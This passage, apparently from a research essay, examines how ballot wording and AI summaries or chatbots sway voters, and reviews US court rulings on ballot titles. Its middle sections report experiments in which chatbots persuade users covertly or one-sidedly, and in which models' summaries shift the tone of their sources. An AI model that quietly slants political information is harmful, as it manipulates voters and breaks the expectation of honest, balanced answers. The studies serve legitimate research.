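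Voters seem much less likely to correct a slanted description by reading the measure itself. In a smaller 2012 experiment, Burnett and Kogan put a highlighted link to the full text directly under the ballot summary, and only 6% of participants clicked it.

### A mistake in Fresno County

Survey participants aren't exposed to a campaign as they answer, so results from real elections are especially valuable. In California in 2010, courts ordered changes to the ballot language of two measures, but Fresno County failed to make them. Its voters saw the old wording while the rest of the state saw the new. Binder, Childers and Johnson (2015), in *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior*, treated this as a natural experiment, meaning an event outside the researchers' control that creates groups they can compare.

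Proposition 22, which dealt with the allocation of state and local tax revenue, got relatively little attention, while both sides campaigned hard over Proposition 23, which would have overturned the state's global warming law. The wording affected the vote on Proposition 22 but had no statistically significant effect on Proposition 23. Binder and colleagues also ran a survey with the same wordings in a place where neither measure was prominent, to help separate the effect of the campaign from that of the subject.

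This is the best evidence that campaigns reduce the effect of wording, but it is limited. Fresno County differs from the rest of California in many ways, so the researchers had to estimate how it would have voted with the corrected text. Because the study covered only one county and two measures, wording could have shifted the vote on Proposition 23 by a few points without the effect reaching statistical significance.

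### Plain language and specific promises

Wording can change votes without obviously favoring a side. In 2021, Pennsylvania voters decided two ballot questions, including whether to let the legislature end a disaster emergency without the governor's approval. Republican officials thought the state's wording of both questions was biased. Yost's *Ballot Initiative Experiment* reports a Franklin & Marshall College test in which participants read either the official version of one question or a plainer version by the college's researchers. Some also received background information about emergency declarations.

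| Wording | Yes without background information | Yes with background information |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 25% | 37% |
| Plain | 42% | 42% |

The background information closed more than half of the gap and made no difference to people who had read the plain version. This suggests that the gap arose partly because the official version was hard to understand. If the only problem had been bias, an explanation of emergency declarations should have helped less. Pennsylvania voters still approved both questions under the official wording.

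Hillary Shulman and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern across many measures. In two experiments with a total of 240 registered voters in Ohio, participants read real measures from other states that had received little news coverage and no campaign money, 40 in the first experiment and 24 in the second. According to The Journalist's Resource, participants were more likely to vote yes when a measure used common words, and more likely to vote no or abstain when it used jargon. They appear to have read each measure in its original wording, so some of the difference may come from the measures' topics rather than their wording. For example, a measure about parks is easier to describe in common words than one about bond refinancing, and it may also be more popular.

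Braidwood tested whether more specific language about spending changes support for a measure. One version proposed raising a Florida county's monthly waste collection fee by $1.75 and listed the new rates. The other gave the same rates and added that the money would pay for maintenance, operations and capital needs of the waste system. Both were 53 words long, so length could not explain a difference. Across two experiments with 341 and 689 participants, mostly students, the more specific language increased support and made people more certain about how the government would spend the money.

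These results pose a particular problem for AI summaries because people often use chatbots to get simpler language, and simpler language seems to help the yes side even when the summary is accurate and complete. Simplifying a measure is not slant in the usual sense, and it would be strange to keep it confusing to be fair to its opponents. But an AI tool that explains a measure's benefits in concrete terms and leaves the costs in the original legal language would give the yes side an advantage without omitting anything.

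### Whether titles decide elections

The first argument that titles decide elections is the size of these effects, since a swing of 11 or 12 points is larger than the margin in many contests. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, lists vote counts for ten California measures in November 2024, and a shift of 12 points in the right direction would have reversed eight of the results. Even small effects can matter. Augenblick and Nicholson studied a decade of elections in San Diego County, where the same contest appeared at different places on different ballots. They estimated that placing measures at the top would have lowered the no vote by 3.2 points, which would have changed the outcome for 24 measures, or 6% of those they studied.

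Wording may matter less in real elections, where voters also hear from campaigns, newspapers and friends. Endorsements weakened the effect in Burnett and Kogan's survey, and the fight over Proposition 23 may have done the same in Fresno County. Most of the experiments also asked people for an immediate answer after they had seen the measure for the first time, when the text is likely to influence them most. If the true effect of a title is closer to two points than to 12, it would have reversed only two of the ten California results.

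Each argument is probably right about a different kind of measure. On a measure with millions of dollars in advertising, a slanted title is unlikely to matter unless the vote is very close. On an obscure one, the title may be most of what voters know. A measure with little advertising can still be important. Proposition 22, for example, affected the budgets of local governments across California.

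Negative information may also move votes more than positive information. Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz surveyed 956 Massachusetts voters and 1,000 adults nationally about six issues. Participants heard a short argument for a measure, a short argument against it, or neither. Opposing arguments cut support by about 9 to 24 percentage points. Supporting arguments had much less effect, and on second-trimester abortion they added less than one point. If this holds for summaries, leaving out Measure A's senior discount would change more votes than leaving out its grocery exemption.

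### AI guides that try to be fair

Ash and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment on AI and real ballot measures. In October 2024 they assigned each of 1,463 California voters to one of three propositions and provided either the state's official voter guide or BallotBot, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini that drew its answers from the same guide. Everyone then took a five-question quiz and could consult their source while answering.

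BallotBot made no difference to accuracy on questions whose answers appeared in the first page or two of the guide. On in-depth questions, people with the guide got 76% right and people with BallotBot scored 13.7 percentage points higher, which cut the error rate by more than half. BallotBot users were also about half as likely to feel highly certain of a wrong answer. A week later, without either source, the two groups did equally well. One reason may be that about a third of the messages participants sent to BallotBot were pasted quiz questions. The results show that a chatbot helps people look things up, but not that they remember what they find.

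After the election, 913 participants reported whether and how they had voted. The table gives the results for those who voted on their assigned measure. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Measure | Yes votes, guide group | Difference with BallotBot | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 32, minimum wage | 66% | +1.0 points | −10 to +12 |
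| Proposition 33, rent control | 53% | +8.6 points | −5 to +22 |
| Proposition 36, drug and theft penalties | 53% | +9.0 points | −3 to +21 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. In their conclusion, Ash and colleagues write that the chatbot did not change voting decisions, but the data are too imprecise to support this. All three estimates are in the direction of yes, and their weighted average is about +6 points, with a range from −1 to +13. That range includes both no effect and an effect as large as Hastings and Cann's. Any real effect could come from simpler language, as in the Ohio experiments, even if BallotBot's answers were not slanted.

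A second trial covered the same election. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* compared an AI voter guide with the sources people normally used, in an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. The guide drew on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia. Its users said they were more likely to vote, felt less hostile toward the other party, and chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences. They also rated the guide as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased.

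The better match between policies and candidates is a good sign, because a guide that pushed everyone toward one party would probably have made the match worse for many people. The ratings are weaker evidence, because omissions are hard to notice, so a skillfully slanted guide might get the same ratings. The Stanford team plans to compare a similar tool, VoteMate, with leading models on accuracy and neutrality.

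### Summaries that change the tone of their source

Neither guide was slanted on purpose, so these trials cannot show what slant does. A widely reported study of product reviews comes somewhat closer. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, researchers at the university gave 70 people either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. (The university's announcement calls this "32% more likely", but it is a gap of 32 percentage points. In relative terms the increase is about 62%.)

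This figure is weak evidence about ordinary summaries, because the researchers chose examples in which the model had drastically changed the tone, such as from negative to positive. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), found that such reversals are rare. The team used a model to label each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and counted how often the labels differed. They tested four models on 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews.

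Overall, the label changed in about 22% of cases, and in 26.5% in the later version of the study. But most changes were mild. Among product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, and only 1.4% to 2.2% of summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model changed the tone of 34.5% of product reviews, while the other three models changed 14.5% to 16%. All four are now old, and the rates for current models may be quite different.

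Alessa and colleagues also checked whether summaries rely too much on the beginning of a text. They split each source into thirds and measured how similar the summary was to each part. By their threshold, 4% to 8% of summaries clearly favored the first third over the middle. This small preference could matter for ballot measures, because the order of a legal text has little to do with what voters care about, and a detail such as a repealed discount may well appear near the end.

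### Accurate summaries with a political slant

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries that were factually accurate but politically slanted. The 1,912 participants read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read text from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had prompted to write as a historian and teacher (the default version) or from a liberal or conservative point of view. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

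| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by about the same amount, while the conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have written a less convincing conservative text because the request conflicted with its own leanings.

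These effects are modest, at most a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. But each came from a short text about events decades in the past, and the questions were about general political views. A summary of a ballot measure is about the very question the voter has to answer, so its effect could be larger. The default summaries had a more liberal effect than Wikipedia, but Wikipedia may have its own slant, so the experiment cannot show which was closer to neutral.

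Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, studied the format in which most people now meet AI summaries. They showed 2,004 people mock search results on one of four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and a control group saw no summary. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes in the expected direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary, so this is a small to moderate effect.)

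Support for related policies fell by about the same amount among people who read about harms, but it did not clearly rise among those who read about benefits. This resembles Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz's finding that opposing arguments are stronger, although the difference between the two kinds of summary was not statistically significant. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, but placement made no clear difference to policy support. Summaries that stressed benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the issue, and many voters know little about the ballot measures they vote on.

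### Chatbots built to persuade

Experiments with deliberately slanted chatbots have produced larger effects. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk with models that argued for a candidate or a ballot measure. About 500 people took part in the experiment on the ballot measure, Massachusetts's Question 4 on legalizing psychedelics, according to Scientific American. Support for the measure moved by roughly 10 to 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100, Smithsonian Magazine reports. The effect in the US presidential race was only about two to four points. Most people had firm opinions of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, but probably few did about psychedelics.

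The models persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence. In a Canadian version of the experiment, Lin and colleagues told some models to avoid facts. Models arguing for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of participants who would vote for him by about seven percentage points when they were allowed to use facts, and by about two and a half points when they were not. Summaries consist almost entirely of facts, so a one-sided selection of them may be more persuasive than openly emotional language. However, the experiment doesn't show how well true facts work by themselves, because some of the models' claims were inaccurate.

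Participants in these conversations knew they were hearing an argument. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) tested a less obvious bias. Participants discussed unfamiliar political topics with a model that leaned liberal, leaned conservative, or had no deliberate lean. Those who used a leaning model tended to move toward its side, in several cases against the usual view of their own party. For example, Democrats who talked to a conservative model became more supportive of conservative positions, and Republicans who talked to a liberal model became less supportive of them. Only about 6% of participants asked the model for its opinion, so most of the influence came through ordinary requests.

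In the latest follow-up, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether any of this would happen outside an experiment. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota use it for several months. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fit the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation with one that argued openly.

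The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated a survey question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a hypothetical ballot proposal. Hidden persuasion changed the vote by about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant, while the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

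Part of the gap arose because people rarely received any persuasion. The subject came up in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. But rarity doesn't explain most of the gap. Among people who did receive hidden persuasion, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their views moved no further. One explanation Velez and colleagues offer is that a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. The chatbot typically used about 54 words on the subject when it came up, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

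Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. This is convincing for a company that wants to slip politics into conversations about recipes or travel, but less so for summaries, because a voter who asks what a measure does has already raised the subject and will read the whole answer. Such voters may be few, but they could still be misled. The paper cites an analysis by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, in which only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

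A smaller test in the same project is a better guide to their situation. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It gave some a more positive view and others a balanced account of the advantages and disadvantages. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion about basic income, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The topics differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a slanted answer to a direct question has a real but moderate effect.

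### Whether warnings help

If people discount sources they distrust, a warning about bias should make a slanted chatbot less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held a view that most economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored sources from the opposing party. The strongest version of the warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

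The strong warning reduced persuasion by 28%. Of the participants who saw no warning, 34% completely reversed their position, compared with 22% of those who saw the strong warning. People who read the warning wrote and argued more, which suggests that they were resisting the model's points and had not just stopped paying attention. In Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short warning also reduced changes in attitudes and beliefs by about two points.

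Neither result suggests that warnings are a good solution to slanted summaries. Even with the strong warning, more than two thirds of the persuasive effect remained. The researchers had told ChatGPT to stay truthful, so the participants who resisted were mostly resisting accurate information. A general warning neither helps readers tell a fair summary from a slanted one nor supplies the facts that a slanted summary leaves out.

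### The experiment nobody has run

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested how true but slanted AI summaries of a real ballot measure affect votes. Ash and colleagues used real measures, but their chatbot was meant to be neutral. Lin and colleagues used a real measure and one-sided models, but the models' output was open advocacy and included some false claims. Shu and colleagues' summaries were accurate and slanted, but they were about history. The experiments on official wording cover a similar subject, and some of their texts are as short as a chatbot's answer, but those texts were written by people.

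The evidence suggests that a slanted summary could shift its readers' votes by several percentage points on an obscure measure, and by much less on a measure with a vigorous campaign. The effect on the overall result would be smaller, because only some voters use AI. If 8% of voters consulted a tool that shifted their yes vote by 10 percentage points, the total yes vote would change by 0.8 points. A change that small could decide only a very close contest, though the share of voters who rely on AI is likely to grow.

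A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could have an AI write favorable, hostile and balanced summaries of a real measure, check that every sentence is true, and randomly assign each voter one to read. They would then ask how each person would vote and what they think the measure does. Some participants should also see endorsements, to imitate a campaign, and everyone should be able to abstain. The study would need roughly 1,600 people per version to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points between two versions. By comparison, BallotBot's vote estimates came from 218 to 262 people per measure, split between two groups.

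## What US courts require of a ballot title

States regulate official ballot wording partly because the people who write it often have a stake in the vote. Voters who object can usually ask a judge to order a change, but they may have only days to do so. The standards come almost entirely from state law. In *Burton v. Georgia* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the U.S. Constitution requires only that the wording not deceive voters about which amendment they are deciding.

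Eight states treat the wording of initiatives like this:

| State | What the wording must do | Main author | What a court can do if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Give a "true and impartial" statement of purpose that is neither an argument nor likely to create prejudice | Attorney General | Order new wording |
| Washington | Give a true and impartial description and, as far as reasonably possible, create no prejudice | Attorney General | Write the final title itself |
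| Oregon | Identify the subject, state the result of a yes and a no vote, and summarize the measure impartially | Attorney General | Change the title or send it back |
| Massachusetts | Give a "fair, concise summary" | Attorney General | Keep the measure off the ballot |
| Ohio | Identify the substance of the proposal without misleading voters or arguing for a side | Ballot Board, a five-member state panel | Send the wording back |
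| Florida | Explain the chief purpose in "clear and unambiguous language" | Sponsors | Remove the measure or void the vote |
| Arkansas | Be intelligible, honest and impartial | Sponsors, with the Attorney General's approval | Remove the measure or stop the count |
| Colorado | Express the measure's true intent and meaning correctly and fairly, without catch phrases | Title board | Send the title back |

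Together, these tests prohibit titles that are false, omit a material fact, use argumentative wording, or leave the measure's effect unclear. For Measure A, the title "Rescues stranded night workers" would be argumentative. "Amends section 4 of the city revenue code" would be accurate and neutral, but nobody could tell from it what a yes vote would do.

Most states forbid all four in some form. Oregon's format is especially good at preventing unclear effects because its statement of what happens if the measure fails usually has to describe current law. Arkansas comes closest to naming selective emphasis. In *Bradley v. Hall* (1952), its Supreme Court held that a title must be free of partisan coloring and of any misleading tendency, whether by "amplification, of omission, or of fallacy".

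### Leaving out the current law

In *Askew v. Firestone* (1982), one of Florida's most influential rulings on ballot wording, the Florida Supreme Court took a constitutional amendment proposed by the legislature off the ballot because its summary, which contained no false statement, did not mention an existing ban on lobbying. According to the summary, the amendment would prohibit former legislators and statewide officers from lobbying state bodies for two years after leaving office unless they disclosed their finances. But Florida's constitution already barred them from lobbying their old colleagues for two years, with no exception for disclosure. The amendment would have let them lobby sooner if they disclosed their finances, while the summary made it sound like a new restriction.

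The court used the same reasoning in *Armstrong v. Harris* (2000), this time after the election. In 1998 more than 70% of Florida's voters had approved an amendment whose title began "Preservation of the death penalty". The amendment also replaced the state's ban on "cruel or unusual" punishment with the narrower federal standard of "cruel and unusual", which affected every criminal sentence, not just executions. The title and summary stressed the death penalty and did not explain that voters would be giving up a broader state right. The court voided the amendment 4–3. Florida's voters approved a reworded version in 2002.

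Missouri had a similar dispute over a 2026 abortion measure. Voters had added abortion rights to the state constitution in 2024, and Republican legislators proposed an amendment to repeal them. Their summary said the amendment would allow abortions in medical emergencies and in cases of rape, incest or fetal anomaly. Current law already allowed those abortions and many others. *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast* (Lucas, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, reports that a state court ruled the wording insufficient because it did not mention the repeal, and that the Missouri Court of Appeals agreed and rewrote it.

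The ballot question for Utah's Amendment D (2024) combined an omission with favorable language. The state's Supreme Court had recently limited the legislature's power to undo citizens' initiatives, and the amendment would have let legislators change or repeal any of them. The Republican leaders of the two chambers wrote the question, which asked whether to "strengthen the initiative process", partly by "clarifying" the ability of voters and legislative bodies to amend laws. The League of Women Voters of Utah and others sued. The Supreme Court ruled that the question did not describe the amendment clearly enough for voters to express their will, and that the legislature had failed to publish the amendment in newspapers as the state constitution requires.

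California's courts have been more forgiving of this kind of omission. The state's 2024 Proposition 5 would have lowered the vote needed to approve local bonds for housing and infrastructure from two-thirds to 55%. The Attorney General's ballot label gave the 55% figure but not the existing two-thirds requirement. The Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association, which opposed the measure, persuaded a trial judge to order a clarification. Law Commentary's *California Ballot Proposition About Bond Measure Will Not Mislead Voters* reports that the Attorney General appealed, arguing that the law presumes voters know existing law. The appeals court restored the original label. Justice Robie called it factually accurate and could not see how a voter would misunderstand the measure's purpose, even from the label alone.

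A reader who didn't know about the two-thirds rule could easily have taken "Allows local bonds … with 55% voter approval" to mean a new power with a new safeguard, when the measure would have weakened an existing safeguard. The presumption that voters know the law is convenient for judges, but it seems unrealistic when many voters don't even know which measures are on their ballots. Florida's Supreme Court made no such presumption in 2021, when it rejected a marijuana initiative because the summary said the measure "permits" adult use without mentioning that federal law would still forbid it.

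### A true sentence that a court treated as false

In June 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts kept a popular tax cut off the ballot because of one phrase in its summary. The initiative would have lowered the state income tax from 5% to 4% over three years. Attorney General Andrea Campbell's summary told voters that it would lower the rates on interest and dividends and on other personal income, such as wages, "other than interest, dividends or capital gain income". The initiative's text did not mention capital gains, but current law ties the rate on most long-term capital gains to the rate on wages, so cutting the wage rate would also have cut the capital gains rate.

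Eight voters sued. Campbell replied that the summary had, at most, omitted a side effect. The initiative's supporters, who joined the case to defend the summary, pointed out that the phrase "other than" also excluded interest and dividends from the second category, even though the first category plainly covered them. They argued that voters would therefore read the phrase as a technical description of one kind of income rather than a promise about capital gains.

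The court unanimously disagreed. Justice Georges (2026) wrote in *Lewis Finfer & others vs. Attorney General & others* that "other than" ordinarily means "except for", so a reasonable voter would conclude that the tax on capital gains would stay the same. The court treated the wording as a misstatement, not merely an omission.

The sentence was literally true, though. It listed two categories of income whose tax rates would fall, and both would have fallen. It did not state that every other rate would stay the same, but voters would have inferred this from the exclusion, much as readers of the favorable summary of Measure A infer that bus fares won't change. In effect, the court treated a strong implicature as part of what the summary stated. A fact-checker comparing the sentence with the initiative's text might well have approved it, since that text did not mention capital gains either.

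Massachusetts is more tolerant of omissions in a ballot summary than of misstatements. A summary must not be "partisan, colored, argumentative, or in any way one sided", and it must cover the main outlines of the measure, but the Attorney General does not have to explain every consequence. In earlier cases the court had accepted incomplete summaries partly because public debate and other official materials could fill the gaps. Georges doubted that campaign materials could correct a wrong impression from a summary that voters expect to be neutral. The official explanations of a yes and a no vote could not correct that impression because they didn't mention capital gains.

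In Massachusetts, even a clear misstatement invalidates a summary only if it is significantly misleading and likely to influence voters. In 1981 the court excused an error in the summary of a property tax measure because it affected only some localities and the measure's own text gave the correct information. The 2026 error concerned a statewide tax, and the supporters conceded that it could matter to many people selling a home as well as to the very wealthy.

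Under this approach, the summary might have survived if Campbell had never mentioned capital gains, although voters would have known no more about how the measure affected them. The rule is still defensible, because readers who are told that capital gains are excluded have no reason to look further, as they may if the summary doesn't mention them.

### Loaded words

Judges disagree more about wording that favors a side without creating an identifiable false belief. Colorado's Supreme Court forbids catch phrases, meaning words that win support for a proposal without helping voters understand it. In 2000 the court rejected a title for an initiative on English instruction because it used the phrase "as rapidly and effectively as possible". Most people would want children to learn English quickly. The dispute was over whether the initiative's immersion classes were the fastest way to teach them,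 and the phrase assumed they were.

A California judge struck out a similar phrase in 2024. The Santa Ana city council had asked voters whether to let noncitizen residents, "including those who are taxpayers and parents", vote in city elections. According to LAist's *Judge orders Santa Ana to remove flawed language from ballot measure*, the lawsuit objected that the phrase made the proposal look more favorable by "highlighting sympathetic groups of voters". The phrase was true, since many noncitizens are taxpayers and parents. But the measure would also have covered noncitizens who were neither, so deleting the phrase removed no information about who could vote.

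California courts have also changed loaded words in statewide measures. In 2010, a court replaced "major polluters" with "major sources of emissions" in Proposition 23, one of the corrections that Fresno County failed to make.

The title of Proposition 15 (2020) was less blatant. It described the measure as increasing "funding sources" for schools and local government by "changing tax assessment" of commercial and industrial property. Opponents wanted the title to call the measure a tax increase. A judge found that the wording might be "somewhat misleading" but let it stand. In a statement printed by the California Globe, Jon Coupal, who led the taxpayers' group on the losing side of the lawsuit, complained that opponents or supporters had sued over six of the 12 titles and summaries the Attorney General wrote that year.

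In 2024 Ohio's courts accepted stronger language. Issue 1 would have replaced a redistricting commission of politicians with one of citizens. Its supporters, who included most of the state's leading Democrats, described it as a ban on gerrymandering, or drawing districts to benefit a party. The Republican-controlled Ballot Board told voters that the new commission would be "required to gerrymander" districts to favor the two largest parties. The board based this on a rule that each party's share of seats should roughly match its share of the statewide vote.

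The Ohio Supreme Court ordered the board to fix two other passages but kept this one, with four Republican justices outvoting three Democrats. The majority reasoned roughly that anyone who draws boundaries to produce a particular partisan result is gerrymandering, even if the result is proportional. The word can mean that, but most voters probably understand gerrymandering as giving a party more seats than its votes would justify, which the measure was meant to prevent. If so, this wording created a false belief, and the court should have treated it more like the Massachusetts tax summary. Voters rejected Issue 1 by about 54% to 46%.

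Virginia's Democratic legislature used equally loaded language in April 2026, this time in favor of its own measure. It asked voters to let it temporarily adopt new congressional districts "to restore fairness in the upcoming elections". The new map would have turned a 6–5 Democratic advantage into 10–1, Lucas reports. Democrats could argue that the phrase meant national fairness, since Republican states such as Texas had redrawn their own maps. But that argument was in dispute, so it belonged in the campaign rather than the ballot question.

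Republicans sued, and a state judge blocked the measure partly because of its wording. The Virginia Supreme Court let the vote go ahead, and 51% voted yes, a margin so narrow that the two-word phrase could plausibly have changed the outcome. The court later invalidated the amendment because the legislature had not followed the required procedure, so its decision did not depend on the phrase.

### Proposition 39

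The fullest recent example is California's Proposition 39, the 2026 voter identification measure. Attorney General Rob Bonta, a Democrat, first gave it the title about additional requirements, and in July replaced this with the one that begins "Prohibits citizens from voting". Carl DeMaio, a Republican legislator who led the campaign for the measure, accused him of trying to rig the vote, according to KPBS's *Lawsuit over voter ID initiative language is a California tradition* (2026). Supporters asked a court to restore the first title or at least to remove the words "prohibits citizens from voting". (Democratic legislative leaders filed a separate suit over the supporters' own argument in the voter guide.)

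Judge Jennifer Rockwell rejected the supporters' petition on August 6 in *Californians for Voter ID, Yes on 39, et al. vs Weber* (Sacramento County Superior Court, 2026). Her ruling addresses three arguments.

Supporters first argued that the title was false because the measure would not have stopped anyone from casting a ballot and only determined which ballots officials would count. Rockwell answered that the text required identification each time people voted in person, so those without it could not cast a ballot. Mail voters had to provide part of an identification number, which the judge considered a form of government-issued identification. Rockwell added that even if the measure only affected counting, a person whose ballot doesn't count has not really voted. This part of the ruling is convincing, because the supporters' distinction would have made little difference to someone whose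 ballot officials threw out.

They also objected because the ballot label did not mention that the measure required officials to maintain accurate voter lists and use their best efforts to verify citizenship, and the summary mentioned only an annual report on how many voters officials had verified. Rockwell accepted Bonta's reply that the report was the only new duty and that the other duties reflected existing law.

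The evidence for this is weaker. The ruling relies on two sentences from the Legislative Analyst, one saying that officials must remove ineligible people from the rolls and the other saying that voters identify themselves when they vote. Neither shows that officials already had to check citizenship against government data. The California Secretary of State published an analysis that lists that duty, under its own heading, among the changes the measure would make. Rockwell also did not discuss the free voter card, which may be the most important omission for a voter worried about lacking identification.

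Finally, supporters argued that the second title was likely to create prejudice, and cited the first as proof that Bonta could have been neutral. Rockwell held that the earlier wording was irrelevant because the law expressly allows the two titles to differ. The judge added that any objection to the title's "prohibitive framing" was an objection to the measure itself.

That last point is hard to accept, because almost any requirement can be rephrased as a prohibition. "Prohibits adults from driving unless they hold a license" accurately describes a licensing law, but few people would choose it as a neutral title. California law separately requires the title to be true, impartial and unlikely to create prejudice, but Rockwell's finding that the title was true largely decided all three. The first title also had a weakness, since "additional requirements" did not indicate that ballots without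 the right identification would not count. The California Secretary of State's guide avoided the word "prohibits" in its short explanation of a yes vote, which said that voters would have to present additional identifying information each time they vote.

A deputy attorney general representing Bonta argued that the title was misleading only if read in isolation, according to the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*. This was a substantial concession, because many voters do read titles in isolation.

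Lucas reports that the campaign appealed, but the second title remained in the voter guide. Voters rejected the measure on November 3. When the Associated Press called the result, 49% of ballots had been counted and about 60% of those were against the measure (Lathan, 2026, *California voters reject conservative voter ID proposal*).

The title probably did not decide the outcome. Three public polls between March and May, before the change, put support at 44%, 56% and 49%, so support seems to have fallen. But Democratic leaders campaigned hard against the measure, and supporters raised $37 million for it. Reversing a 60–40 result would take a ten-point shift, nearly as large as the effect of the strongest titles in the wording experiments, and heavy campaigning usually reduces such effects.

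### Why judges defer

Proposition 39's supporters had to meet a high burden of proof. A California judge can change a title only on "clear and convincing proof" that it is false, misleading or otherwise illegal, and the courts give the Attorney General "considerable latitude". The Sacramento County Superior Court, quoting earlier decisions, explains that courts defer because a measure may have several reasonable interpretations, there are always many ways to describe it, and a title does not have to list every provision.

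California's appeals courts have reversed trial judges who allowed less of this latitude. In 2010 a judge ordered the words "Retains two-thirds vote required for taxes" removed from the title of Proposition 25, a budget measure, and the appeals court restored them, Courthouse News reported. In 2017 Republicans persuaded a judge to order a new title for an initiative to repeal a gas tax increase, but the appeals court reversed that order, KPBS reports. The 2024 ruling on Proposition 5 also reversed a trial judge.

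Deference also protects titles during the signature drive, when a measure can fail before it reaches the ballot. One initiative would have required schools to notify parents about a child's change of gender identification. In 2024 its supporters objected to Bonta's title, "Restricts rights of transgender youth", saying it was hurting their ability to collect signatures. A judge tentatively sided with Bonta (Austin, *Judge tentatively sides with California AG in fight over ballot measure*).

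Courts have good reasons to give officials some deference. Printing deadlines leave little time for litigation, and a judge who rewrites a title faces the same choices about emphasis as the official did. Judges may also be no less partisan than officials, as the vote in Ohio suggests. Without deference, the losing side would have more reason to challenge every title.

The argument is weaker when the title's author has a political stake. Political scientist Thad Kousser told KPBS that California invites these lawsuits by having a partisan elected official write ballot titles. Republicans have proposed giving the job to the nonpartisan Legislative Analyst, without success. Kousser doubts that a legislative majority that may benefit from the current system will change it.

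Courts in some other states supervise titles more closely. In Washington, anyone dissatisfied with a title can appeal to a county court within five days, and the judge's version is final. Massachusetts courts defer to the Attorney General's interpretation of a measure, but Georges wrote that deference "is not abdication" and asked what a reasonable voter would understand. Under that standard, a court might still have upheld Proposition 39's title as accurate, but it would have had to explain why the title was not one-sided.

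### When the wording fails

The simplest remedy for a defective title is to rewrite it, which gives voters a better description and still lets them vote on the measure. Missouri's appeals court wrote the new text itself, while Colorado's Supreme Court sends a defective title back to the board. A rewrite works only if the court acts before the ballots go to the printer.

Massachusetts courts cannot order a new summary once supporters have collected signatures. Georges explained that more than 85,000 people had signed forms with the defective summary, and that the state constitution has no procedure for correcting it afterward. The supporters asked the court to let Campbell revise the summary voluntarily, but the court refused and removed the measure from the ballot.

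The penalty fell on people who had not written the summary. One poll had shown 66% support for the tax cut, according to Lucas, and Democratic legislative leaders opposed it. In principle, an attorney general could block a measure by describing it badly. There is no sign that Campbell, also a Democrat, meant to do this, and she defended the summary in court. But the rule gives sponsors a strong reason to check an official summary for errors, even ones that seem to help them, before they start collecting signatures.

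Florida treats defective summaries more harshly when citizens propose a measure than when the legislature does. The state's Supreme Court can remove a citizen initiative from the ballot if its summary is defective, and the sponsors then have to start again. Since 2011, the Attorney General has been able to rewrite a defective summary for a measure that the legislature proposed.

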